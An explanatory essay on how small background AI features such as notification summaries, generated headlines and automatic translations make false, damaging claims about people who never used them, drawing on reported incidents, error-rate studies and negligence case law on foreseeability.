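# Foreseeing harm to non-users from minor AI tasks

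## Minor AI tasks and the people they describe

Many AI products do small language jobs in the background of other software. They condense a stack of phone alerts into one line, write a headline for a trending topic, turn a recorded meeting into notes, or translate a post from a language the reader does not know. The text they process is often about someone other than the reader, and an error can falsely attribute a crime or a remark to a person who has never used the product, or report that the person has died. These jobs look safe because a bad summary usually confuses the reader only for a moment, and the original is a tap away. Negligence law, product safety engineering and measurements of model error all bear on whether a developer can foresee harm to the people described, and what it should do about that harm before release.

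### False news under the BBC's name, and a story about bricks

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple introduced for its phones, tablets and computers in 2024, includes a tool that condenses a user's missed alerts into one short notification. The tool reached the United Kingdom in December 2024 and that same week produced a notification under the name of BBC News whose first item read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. He was in a maximum-security prison in Pennsylvania, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. The notification's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, as the BBC acknowledged when it reported its complaint to Apple. Apple declined to comment.

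There had been at least one warning, on 21 November, when the tool apparently summarised a New York Times report about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". A journalist at the investigative website ProPublica posted the screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

More errors followed on 3 January 2025. Users of the BBC News app read that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before he played the final. The story was about his semi-final. Some users of the BBC Sport app then read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and as far as the BBC could establish, the article was about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is openly gay (*Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*).

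Apple first responded to the BBC in January by promising to label the summaries more clearly. Press groups thought this was far too little, and Reporters Without Borders had already asked Apple to withdraw the feature. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post content, Apple turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps and kept them, in italics, for everything else, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) dates the suspension to 16 January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint.

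Nine months earlier, a similar thing had happened on X, Elon Musk's social network. On 16 April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings that kept his team, the Golden State Warriors, out of the playoffs. Basketball fans call a badly missed shot a brick, and that night they joked on X that Thompson was throwing bricks. X had just begun testing a feature in which its chatbot, Grok, wrote headlines and one-paragraph stories from recent posts. Quartz reported that these had replaced the trending section for paying users. Grok generated the headline "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree", which PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* reproduced.

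The story under the headline said Thompson had been accused of vandalising several houses in Sacramento. It described shattered windows, an investigation by the authorities and a shaken community, and said Thompson had not yet issued a statement. It was fifth in the trending list when Engadget published *X's AI bot is so dumb it can't tell the difference*. Small print under the story warned that Grok was an early feature and asked readers to verify its outputs. Basketball fans responded by sarcastically posting that the story was true. Since the feature worked from posts on X, their jokes also gave it new source material. Axelrod (2024), writing for the sports media site Awful Announcing, thought a viral post from a rival team's fan account had prompted the story. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) later listed it alongside Grok's false stories that India's government had ejected its prime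 minister and that Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv.

### Users, non-users and two kinds of bad statement

The user of an AI output is the person who requests or receives it. A non-user, or third party, is a person or organisation that the output affects but that did not request it or agree to the product's terms. For the false alerts, the user was the iPhone's owner, and the non-users were Mangione, Nadal and the BBC, whose name appeared above claims it had never published.

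*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of publicly reported incidents, makes almost the same distinction between "interacting" stakeholders, who deal with a system directly and intentionally, and "non-interacting" ones, who do not. Most of the incidents in its dataset harmed people or organisations in the non-interacting group, which makes it hard to treat harm to outsiders as unusual. However, the dataset covers generative AI in general and includes only incidents that became public, so it cannot show how often a summary or a translation goes wrong.

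A minor task is a capability, such as summarising or labelling, whose errors normally do the user little harm. The definition does not cover harm to anyone else.

An unsupported statement is a claim in the output that the source text does not contain or imply. *What's under the hood* (2024), a study of how well automatic metrics catch errors in meeting summaries, separates extrinsic hallucinations, which introduce events that the original did not contain or that contradict it, from intrinsic ones, which misrepresent events that did occur. Both kinds are unsupported. The broken windows in Sacramento were extrinsic, and "Netanyahu arrested" was intrinsic because there was a real warrant behind it. The Thompson case shows that a claim can match the source's words and still be unsupported, since the posts did contain the words about throwing bricks. Support depends on what a competent reader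 would have taken those words to mean.

An adverse statement is a claim that would damage a person's reputation, safety, work or relationships if people believed it. An output can be unsupported without being adverse to the person it names. The Littler alert, for example, flattered Littler and embarrassed only the BBC. The Nadal alert is harder to classify. Being gay is not discreditable, but falsely announcing that someone is gay can disrupt their relationships and, in some countries, put them in danger. This is why the definition covers more than reputation.

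### Why user feedback does not catch these errors

Consumer software normally gets better because its faults annoy the people who use it. They complain, give it a bad rating or switch it off, and the developer sees the change in its metrics and fixes the fault. This process can fail at several points when the error is about a non-user.

The user loses very little. Someone who glanced at a phone and read that Nadal had come out was only misinformed about a tennis player, and did not lose money or miss an appointment because of it.

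The user is not well placed to notice an error either. People read a summary to avoid reading the original, and reading the original is the only way to find out that the summary is wrong. Errors in a translation are even harder to notice, because the reader cannot read the original at all. The Mangione item was also the only false one of three, and because the other two were accurate, a reader had no reason to open the app and check.

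The developer's measurements also focus on the user. Before Apple released its summaries, human graders scored 750 responses for each use case on five dimensions, and Apple reported the shares of good and poor results under the heading of human satisfaction (Apple, 2024). It also committed to improving its tools "with the help of user feedback". Apple's 2026 overview of its third generation of models repeats that commitment and again relies on graders' preferences and satisfaction, although its graders also assess truthfulness.

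Apple acknowledged in its 2024 account that summaries sometimes drop important nuance, and reported that the summariser did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples. But a test for amplification appears to start from material that is already sensitive, unlike an article about a darts semi-final. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If one summary in 5,000 contained a damaging falsehood about somebody, graders checking a random sample of 750 would see no such summary about 86% of the time.

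The remaining person who might complain is the one the output describes, and that person may never see it. Apple's alerts appeared on strangers' lock screens. The BBC noted that most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone combined a different set of alerts. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood the summaries to come from a small model running on the phone. If so, Nadal's representatives had no web page to find, and nobody could send them a link. Apple provided a way to report a bad summary, but only on the phone that had received it.

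A developer can therefore see satisfaction rise while the harm to non-users stays the same. Such errors are sometimes corrected, as when Apple withdrew the feature from news apps, but that pressure came from outside the feedback system, from a broadcaster with a press office and its own name on the alert, and from journalists who posted screenshots. Outside auditors can supply some of the same pressure. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), for example, measured how often Apple's model invents associations about people. Of the points where the signal is lost, the developer has the most control over the choice of what to measure. Graders can find these errors without waiting for a complaint if they check each output against its source and ask whom a mistake would hurt.

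### What moves the cost of an error onto a non-user

Plenty of errors in minor tasks do no harm to outsiders. Whether one does depends on six features of the output:

- it names or identifies someone;
- it may be adverse to them;
- the product shows it unrequested;
- it borrows the name of a trusted source;
- it reaches many people;
- its subject cannot correct it.

Identification and adversity are nearly necessary for harm. An output that identifies nobody, or contains nothing damaging about the person it identifies, can harm hardly anyone, however widely it spreads. Identification does not require a name, since everyone who opens a case file can tell who "the client" is.

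The other features affect how many people come to believe the claim and how long it stands. A chatbot's false answer about a private person reaches no one until somebody asks about them, whereas an alert or a trending story shows the claim to people who never asked. Apple's summaries, for example, were on by default. People are also more likely to trust an AI answer that cites a trusted brand like the BBC, even when the answer is wrong, according to internal BBC research cited by CJR. If the person described has no way to get the claim corrected, it stands until the developer happens to hear of it.

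The table applies the features to the two incidents already told and to some harder cases.

| Output | Identifies someone | Adverse | Unrequested | Borrowed name | Reach | Can the subject correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alert on Mangione | Yes | Yes | Yes | BBC News | Unknown | No |
| Grok story on Thompson | Yes | Yes | Yes | None beyond X itself | A trending list | Only by public denial |
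| Meeting notes | Yes | Sometimes | For most recipients | The official record | A few colleagues | If they see the notes |
| Facebook translation, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | The man's own account | Police officers | No |
| Meta translation, 2025 | Yes | Arguably | Yes | The politician's own account | The public | Only by deleting his post |
| Recipe summary | No | No | Varies | The recipe's author | Varies | Does not arise |
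| Draft police report | Yes | Often | No | The police | Prosecutors, courts | Late, through a lawyer |

**Meeting notes.** Suppose an AI assistant's notes of a meeting attribute an objection to a colleague who was not there. Perhaps only five people will read the notes, but who they are matters more than how many, because one of them may decide the colleague's next promotion. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of failures in meeting assistants, lists similar errors: statements and objections assigned to the wrong participant, distorted accounts of why someone took a position, and action items with owners and due dates that no one had agreed to. The absent colleague can easily rebut the objection by pointing out that they were not at the meeting, but only if they see the notes.

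The stakes of the same task can be much higher. Social Work Today reported on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which a social worker described an AI summary that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that these tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but could also do serious damage if nobody reviews the output properly. The time saved goes first to the social worker, who is the user, while the client bears the effects of a false entry, even if the client later gains from having a less hurried social worker.

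**A greeting that Facebook translated as a threat.** In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him leaning against a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic phrase for "good morning". Facebook's software translated the phrase as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No officer who knew Arabic read the post before the arrest, and police released him after some hours. Most of this account comes from the newspaper Haaretz. According to *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly detained a man on suspicion of incitement. A Facebook engineering manager admitted the translation error and apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo, published in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook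 Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

The reason the software failed is less certain. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) pointed out that the man had used a colloquial form of the greeting, literally a wish that God give someone a morning, and that changing one letter turns it into a verb for slaughter. This explanation is plausible, but it is only a guess.

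The case strains the definition of a non-user, since the man had a Facebook account and had presumably accepted Facebook's terms. But the police requested and received the translation, so they were its users, and he was a non-user of that output. The case also fits the list of features poorly, because the translation reached almost no one and the input was innocuous, so a filter for sensitive source material would have let it through. The police share the blame for failing to ask an Arabic speaker, but a translation is made for people who cannot check it, so a developer should expect it to go unchecked. The scale of the service also made such harm foreseeable. Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*, and some of the readers were bound to hold power over the writers.

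In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted condolences in Kannada on the death of the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automatically translated them into English. The translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". A false report of death doesn't harm anyone's reputation, so the statement is adverse only because it could disrupt his work and frighten people close to him. The case is otherwise nearly as bad as it could be, because the false claim appeared under the victim's own trusted name. Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* reports that his office complained to Meta that many readers "may not realise" they were reading an automated translation.

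He also had no control over the translation. In The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises*, he pointed out that people who post cannot switch off translation in their readers' feeds. Meta did offer readers a "Rate this translation" link, which is visible in a screenshot that the fact-checking site DigitEye India published. Eight years earlier, a commenter on Language Log had noticed the same invitation under the "attack them" translation. In both cases Facebook asked for ratings from the people least able to judge the translation.

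**A recipe and a body camera.** For a model, summarising an arrest is the same task as summarising a recipe. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which places a generated summary above search results, advised some users to make cheese stick to pizza with "non-toxic glue". The advice was bad, but it concerned no third person, and the user had good reason to check it before eating the result. Ordinary feedback works well for errors like that.

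Several police departments in Utah have tried software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. One draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because a film was playing in the room. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* places the incident in Heber City, with *The Princess and the Frog* on the television, but in The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the city's police chief attributes it to West Jordan and a Harry Potter film. The error was harmless because no one could believe it. If a crime drama had been on, the same fault might have attributed a threat or a confession to a suspect, and an officer who half remembered a noisy room might have failed to correct it. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that reading the draft could alter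 what the officer remembers.

Here the officer is the user and the suspect is the non-user. One sergeant estimates that an officer can save six to eight hours a week with the software. Officers are supposed to review every draft, and supervisors review the result, but review reduces the time saved. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County used a setting that inserts obvious errors in each draft, so that deputies had to read closely enough to find them. With that setting, the time saved was no longer impressive, and the office dropped the software after its trial. A developer who assessed both products together as "summarisation" would miss all of this. A product's description has to include the material that goes in and the people who act on the output.

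### Can public figures look after themselves?

Most of the people in the best-known incidents are famous. Public figures sometimes need no protection, because they have followers, a press office and journalists willing to print a denial. Few people can have kept believing that Thompson was breaking windows in Sacramento, and Siddaramaiah's staff issued a clarification soon after the false report of his death.

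However, people can deny a false claim only if they know about it. The Juno Award-winning Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he learned that a Google AI summary had falsely identified him as a sex offender only when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly, and MacIsaac is suing Google, CKOM reported. His fame gave him an audience for a correction, but it did not help him discover the error before he lost the concert.

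A denial may also fail to reach the people who saw the claim. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* reports that the alert went to "an unknown number of people", and neither Mangione nor the BBC had a list of them. Mangione could not easily have issued a statement from a maximum-security prison, and the BBC corrected the record to protect its own reputation. To deny the claim about him, Nadal would have had to make a public statement about his sexuality in response to a software error.

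Even a prominent complainant may fail to get the output corrected. The media adviser to Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of an Indian state, wrote to Meta on the Thursday, and Meta apologised the same day and said it had fixed the problem. The BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* reports that the English text was still wrong on the Friday. It no longer described the chief minister as dead, but it had the dead actress paying her last respects.

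The objection also relies on unrepresentative cases. Errors about famous people become known because journalists recognise the name and quickly see that the claim is false. But the same translation tool handles posts by millions of Kannada speakers who have no media adviser, and the same summariser condenses private messages about colleagues, neighbours and former partners. If a summary invents an affair or a theft, the reader may well believe it, and the person it describes may never learn why someone has stopped calling. The public learned of the construction worker in the West Bank only because the mistake led to an arrest.

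## How often these tasks go wrong, and how many people the errors reach

Press reports of incidents cannot show how common these errors are, and neither can a product's overall error rate. A summariser could get one summary in ten wrong and hurt no one if all its mistakes were about train times. Another could produce a damaging falsehood only once in 50,000 summaries and still, if it ran on enough phones, produce several every minute.

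The harm to non-users depends on how many unsupported, adverse statements about identifiable people a product generates and how many readers see each one. The number of statements depends on how many outputs the product generates, how often an output identifies someone, and how often such an output makes a false and adverse claim about that person.

### A worked example

Suppose a summariser for phone alerts runs on 10 million devices, and each device produces 20 summaries a day. That makes 200 million summaries. If 2% of them name a person, 4 million summaries a day are about somebody. If 0.1% of those contain a false and adverse claim about that person, the feature generates 4,000 such claims a day:

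10,000,000 × 20 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 4,000

All four inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | False and adverse statements a day |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| 100 million devices | 40,000 |
| 5 summaries per device | 1,000 |
| 10% of summaries name a person | 20,000 |
| 1% of those are false and adverse | 40,000 |
| 0.01% of those are false and adverse | 400 |

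A developer knows roughly how many devices run its feature and how often. It can estimate how many summaries name someone by running a name detector over test messages. The rate of false and adverse claims is much harder to estimate, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the 4,000 figure because a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The other inputs are not extreme. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that Apple's summaries run on hundreds of millions of devices, and 2% is probably a low estimate of the share of summaries that name someone, since private messages are often about people.

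An individual user would hardly notice the problem. In the example, one summary in 50,000 contains a damaging falsehood. A user who receives 20 summaries a day, or 7,300 a year, would see such a falsehood about once every seven years.

Apple's samples of 750 would be far too small for errors this rare. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these summaries, testers would need to check about 150,000 chosen at random. If they checked only summaries that name someone, about 3,000 would be enough, because the error rate among those is one in 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its tests of the model's alignment "does not establish reliability across settings".

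### How faithful are summaries?

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported text, runs a public leaderboard of how often language models add unsupported information to summaries. It asks each model to summarise a set of articles using only what they contain. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

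The results depend heavily on the articles. In an August 2025 copy of Vectara's older leaderboard, the best models had rates of around 1% or below. Late in 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some very long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The lowest rate rose to 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are dated. But a developer can't assume that a stronger model will summarise more faithfully, or that a rate measured on news articles will hold for medical notes.

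Phone alerts are short and mostly simple, which should put their error rate near the lower end. But the model on a phone is small, and a stack of alerts, unlike a single article, mixes unrelated people and events.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because the detector is itself a model that makes mistakes and Vectara has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limits of current detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to work from). They found that an AI judge did substantially better when it was given examples of hallucinations that people had labelled.

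Even a perfect detector would count an invented date and an invented arrest the same, though the difference between them is what matters most to a non-user. The 0.1% in the worked example would result if 1% of summaries naming a person contained something unsupported and a tenth of those additions were adverse to that person. It would also result if 10% of summaries contained something unsupported and a hundredth of the additions were adverse. The leaderboard helps estimate how many summaries contain unsupported additions, but not what share of those additions are adverse.

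An older study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), did try to count both for a different minor task, transcription. It compared recordings with transcripts made by OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made up an association, so about 0.4% of transcripts contained a harmful invention. The figure is now only of historical interest, and not every harmful invention was about an identifiable person, but a developer could use the same method today.

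### What Apple's model adds about people

In February 2026 AI Forensics published tests of the model that writes Apple's summaries. The model has about three billion parameters and runs on the user's device. The testers used a framework that, according to Apple (2025), gives app developers direct access to the model at the core of Apple Intelligence.

They took 200 invented news stories and wrote four versions of each, giving the protagonist a different stated ethnicity in each version. The model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time for White protagonists and 64% for Black ones. The Decoder reports 86% for Hispanic protagonists and 89% for Asian ones.

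The story stated the ethnicity, so all of these mentions were supported. The test measured a bias in which details the model keeps, and such a bias can also do harm. If summaries of crime reports keep a suspect's ethnicity mainly when the suspect is not White, regular readers will get a distorted picture even though every summary is accurate.

The other tests did measure how often the model made up details. They used more than 70,000 short texts, each mentioning two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the ambiguity, but Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases. Of those choices, 67% followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he". Random guessing would match the stereotype about half the time.

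The test most relevant to non-users used 900 ambiguous social scenarios covering eight characteristics, such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The model invented an association in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. In one scenario, one of two clients had tested positive, but the text did not specify which. The model attributed the result to the gay client. In another, one of two panellists did not know the topic, and the model attributed this to the one of short stature. Unsupported negative claims like these could lead to someone losing a job or a friend.

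AI Forensics ran the same comparison on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's. It invented associations in 6% of scenarios, and 59% of those associations were stereotyped. Multiplying the two rates gives stereotyped inventions in about 11% of scenarios for Apple's model and under 4% for Google's. So Apple could probably reduce these errors without waiting for larger models to fit on a phone.

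The Decoder and AppleInsider both say that AI Forensics analysed more than 10,000 summaries in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the 70,000 scenarios AI Forensics reports for the pronoun test alone. But the accounts give the same percentages, and the most relevant ones here come from the 900 social scenarios.

AppleInsider raises the more serious objection that the testers wrote the texts to be ambiguous. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and that real messages may contain fewer unclear pronouns. The objection is right about the 15% figure, which is the rate at which the model invents something when the text is ambiguous, not the share of all summaries that are false.

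But even rare ambiguity can cause many errors. If one in 10,000 of the 200 million daily summaries in the worked example came from a message with this kind of ambiguity, that would be 20,000 summaries a day. At a rate of 15%, the model would invent about 3,000 associations. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and real messages between friends may well be ambiguous more often, because the writer relies on the reader to know who "she" is. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison with Google's model, since both models received the same texts.

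### Why answers to news questions go wrong more often

Studies of AI assistants that answer questions have found much higher error rates. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, is one of the largest. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and how well they separated opinion from fact.

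They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mainly because of its sourcing.

Many of these faults harm no one outside the conversation. For example, ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster in May 2025 that Francis was still pope, a month after he died. Errors in direct quotations are more relevant because a false quotation misrepresents a real person. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotes. These made up about one in twenty of all the answers. Perplexity made up a statement by Birmingham City Council about a strike by refuse workers, and rewrote what the head of their union had said. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's remark to President Zelensky.

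Some errors were small but still unfair. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was under way. The mistake makes it look as if the police waited for the court before looking for the killer, and the BBC's reviewer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". A test that checks only names and facts such as the outcome of the appeal would miss it.

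The 45% figure is for assistants answering questions, so it does not estimate how often a summary goes wrong. A summariser only has to condense the text it is given. An assistant must find sources, identify outdated ones and reconcile them, and it can fail at each step. A grader can check a summary against one document, but has to check an answer against the facts. A summary can therefore be faithful to its source and still repeat false claims, and an answer can be true even if the pages it cites do not support it.

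In the BBC's own part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first study six months earlier. But the share of people who get news from AI chatbots rose from about 7% in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey to 10% in its 2026 survey, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The periods do not match exactly, but growth on that scale would roughly cancel the improvement, leaving the total number of faulty answers about the same. The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026.

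In a more recent test requested by The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using a standard set of factual questions. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). But the pages Google linked to did not fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October.

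Oumi also multiplied its error rate by Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year, and estimated that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This is probably too high. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate holds only if a large share of searches produce an overview and ordinary searches are as error-prone as the test questions. Google disputes the second assumption and says the question set itself contains mistakes. Even a tenth of 51 million would be about 5 million wrong answers an hour.

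Perhaps few of these errors hurt anybody, though. One reported error was the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley museum. Another was a false claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame, which would hardly damage him. Neither Oumi's total nor Vectara's percentages separate out the errors that are adverse to someone.

Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Google may generate a correct overview for one search and a false one for the same search seconds later. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found a few clear inconsistencies, although many answers were reliable. A non-user who hears that an AI summary has accused them of a crime may therefore search their own name and find nothing wrong.

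Good results for a company's main chatbot don't necessarily apply to the smaller features around it. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test that the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries that people see above search results without asking for them did worse.

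### Tests that ask about people by name

Few tests focus on statements about people. OpenAI used one, PersonQA, to test earlier models on publicly available facts about individuals. In April 2025 it reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions, about twice the rate of the older o1. Those models are obsolete, and PersonQA measured recall, whereas a summariser works from a source text.

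Monperrus, a researcher, ran a similar test between April 2025 and February 2026, asking a series of models for his own biography. GPT-5.1 produced two false facts, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several others produced none. A Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which he considered correct. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one person, who has a published record. People with a common name or few mentions online might fare worse.

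Developers can also measure errors in real use. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares GPT-5 with its predecessors. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of answers had at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22%. Separating major errors from minor ones is useful, but an error that is minor to the user can be major to the person it describes. If claims about identifiable people were also labeled, the same exercise would come close to measuring the rate that the worked example had to assume.

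### Many separate errors, or one error that millions see

Each of the 4,000 daily errors in the worked example appears on one phone, and most describe different people. A single false alert that reaches 4 million phones has a thousand times as many readers, but it harms one person, while the 4,000 errors may harm as many as 4,000.

Who reads a claim can matter more than how many people read it, as with the meeting notes, so reach alone does not determine which is worse. If one in a hundred of the separate errors led somebody to act on it, 40 people a day would suffer for something they had not done.

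The single error is also easier to correct. Once someone posts a screenshot, as happened with Apple's false news alerts, the developer can issue one correction that names the error. The developer would have to find 4,000 readers to correct the 4,000 separate errors, without knowing which summaries were wrong.

In other cases, an error that reaches many people does more harm. A false report that someone has died or committed a violent crime can bring threats from strangers, and the subject cannot correct it with millions of people one by one. A trending headline or a translated post by a politician reaches an audience of this size with a single output, so counting outputs would rank it far below the phone summariser.

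The same feature can produce both patterns. The calculation gives an average of about 4,000 errors a day, but the daily number can vary widely. Every phone runs the same model, so a phrase that misleads it on one phone may mislead it on many. If a news app sends an alert to 5 million phones and the model misreads it on a fifth of them, a million people will see a false claim about the same person within minutes. That average could come from months with very few errors and one day with a million, so a developer needs to estimate the worst day as well as the average.

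## Reasonable foreseeability: which harms, and to whom

A developer may know that its summaries will contain false accusations against some people without knowing who those people will be or what the accusations will say. Courts have faced the same difficulty with trains, cars and spilled oil when applying negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts usually hold defendants responsible only for reasonably foreseeable harm, meaning that a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm to that class of people.

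The test is what a careful person would foresee, so a developer isn't excused by never having thought about the people its product describes. The harm doesn't have to be more likely than not. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), about a man injured when a car hit the phone booth he was in, the California Supreme Court counted a risk as foreseeable if a reasonably thoughtful person would allow for it in practice. But a harm isn't foreseeable just because somebody could imagine it. The same court acknowledged in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975) that virtually every act involves some conceivable danger.

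Scale affects whether a harm is reasonably foreseeable. In the worked example of the phone summariser, one summary in 50,000 contained a damaging falsehood about someone. The chance is remote for any single summary, but the product would generate thousands of such falsehoods a day. A developer decides whether to release the product as a whole, so it should judge foreseeability by the daily total.

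### Who is close enough to be at risk?

Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a railway platform when two men ran to catch a departing train. One guard reached out to help the second man aboard while another pushed him from behind, and the man dropped a small package wrapped in newspaper. The package contained fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring her. She sued the railway, and the New York Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928).

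Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, thought the guards might have been careless with the package. But nothing about it suggested danger to someone so far away, so they had not wronged her. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. William Andrews, dissenting, held that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so if an act is careless towards anybody, everyone it injures may sue unless the connection is too remote. Andrews admitted that deciding what is too remote is "practical politics" and not logic.

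Most people harmed by a summary would pass even Cardozo's test. A developer knows that messages and news stories are about people, and a mistake in summarising one could plainly harm anyone it names. Rafael Nadal is a harder case, because the false alert about him apparently came from an article about a different tennis player, and nobody reading that article would have identified Nadal as the person at risk. But Cardozo's test requires only that the developer could foresee harm to a class of people that includes him. A developer that knows its model sometimes confuses similar people can foresee harm to well-known people in the same field. On Andrews's view, Nadal would need to show only that the developer was careless towards someone and that the alert harmed Nadal fairly directly.

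The people who had hoped to attend the concert Ashley MacIsaac lost because of a false AI summary are more like Palsgraf. They missed the music, but a careful developer would hardly have thought of them.

### A burning wharf, an exploding lamp and a cauldron

A defendant who could foresee one kind of harm is not automatically liable for every other kind. In October 1951 careless workers on the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The works manager stopped the welding and made enquiries, then let the work resume because he believed the oil would not catch fire in the open. Two days later, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil. The oil ignited, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

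The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways, but this damage was slight and nobody claimed for it. Under a 1921 English precedent, the operators would still have had to pay for the fire, because careless defendants were liable for all the direct consequences of their carelessness. The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961) rejected that rule. The judges thought it unjust to make someone whose carelessness caused trivial, foreseeable damage pay for grave damage that no one could have foreseen. They held that responsibility depended on "the foresight of the reasonable man", and that the damage had to be of a kind he would have foreseen.

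Minor AI tasks involve a similar pair of harms. Anyone can foresee that a bad summary will briefly confuse its user, which corresponds to the oil on the slipways. The developer has to consider separately whether the summary could foreseeably cause somebody else to lose a job, since this is a different kind of harm to a different person. That harm may well be foreseeable too.

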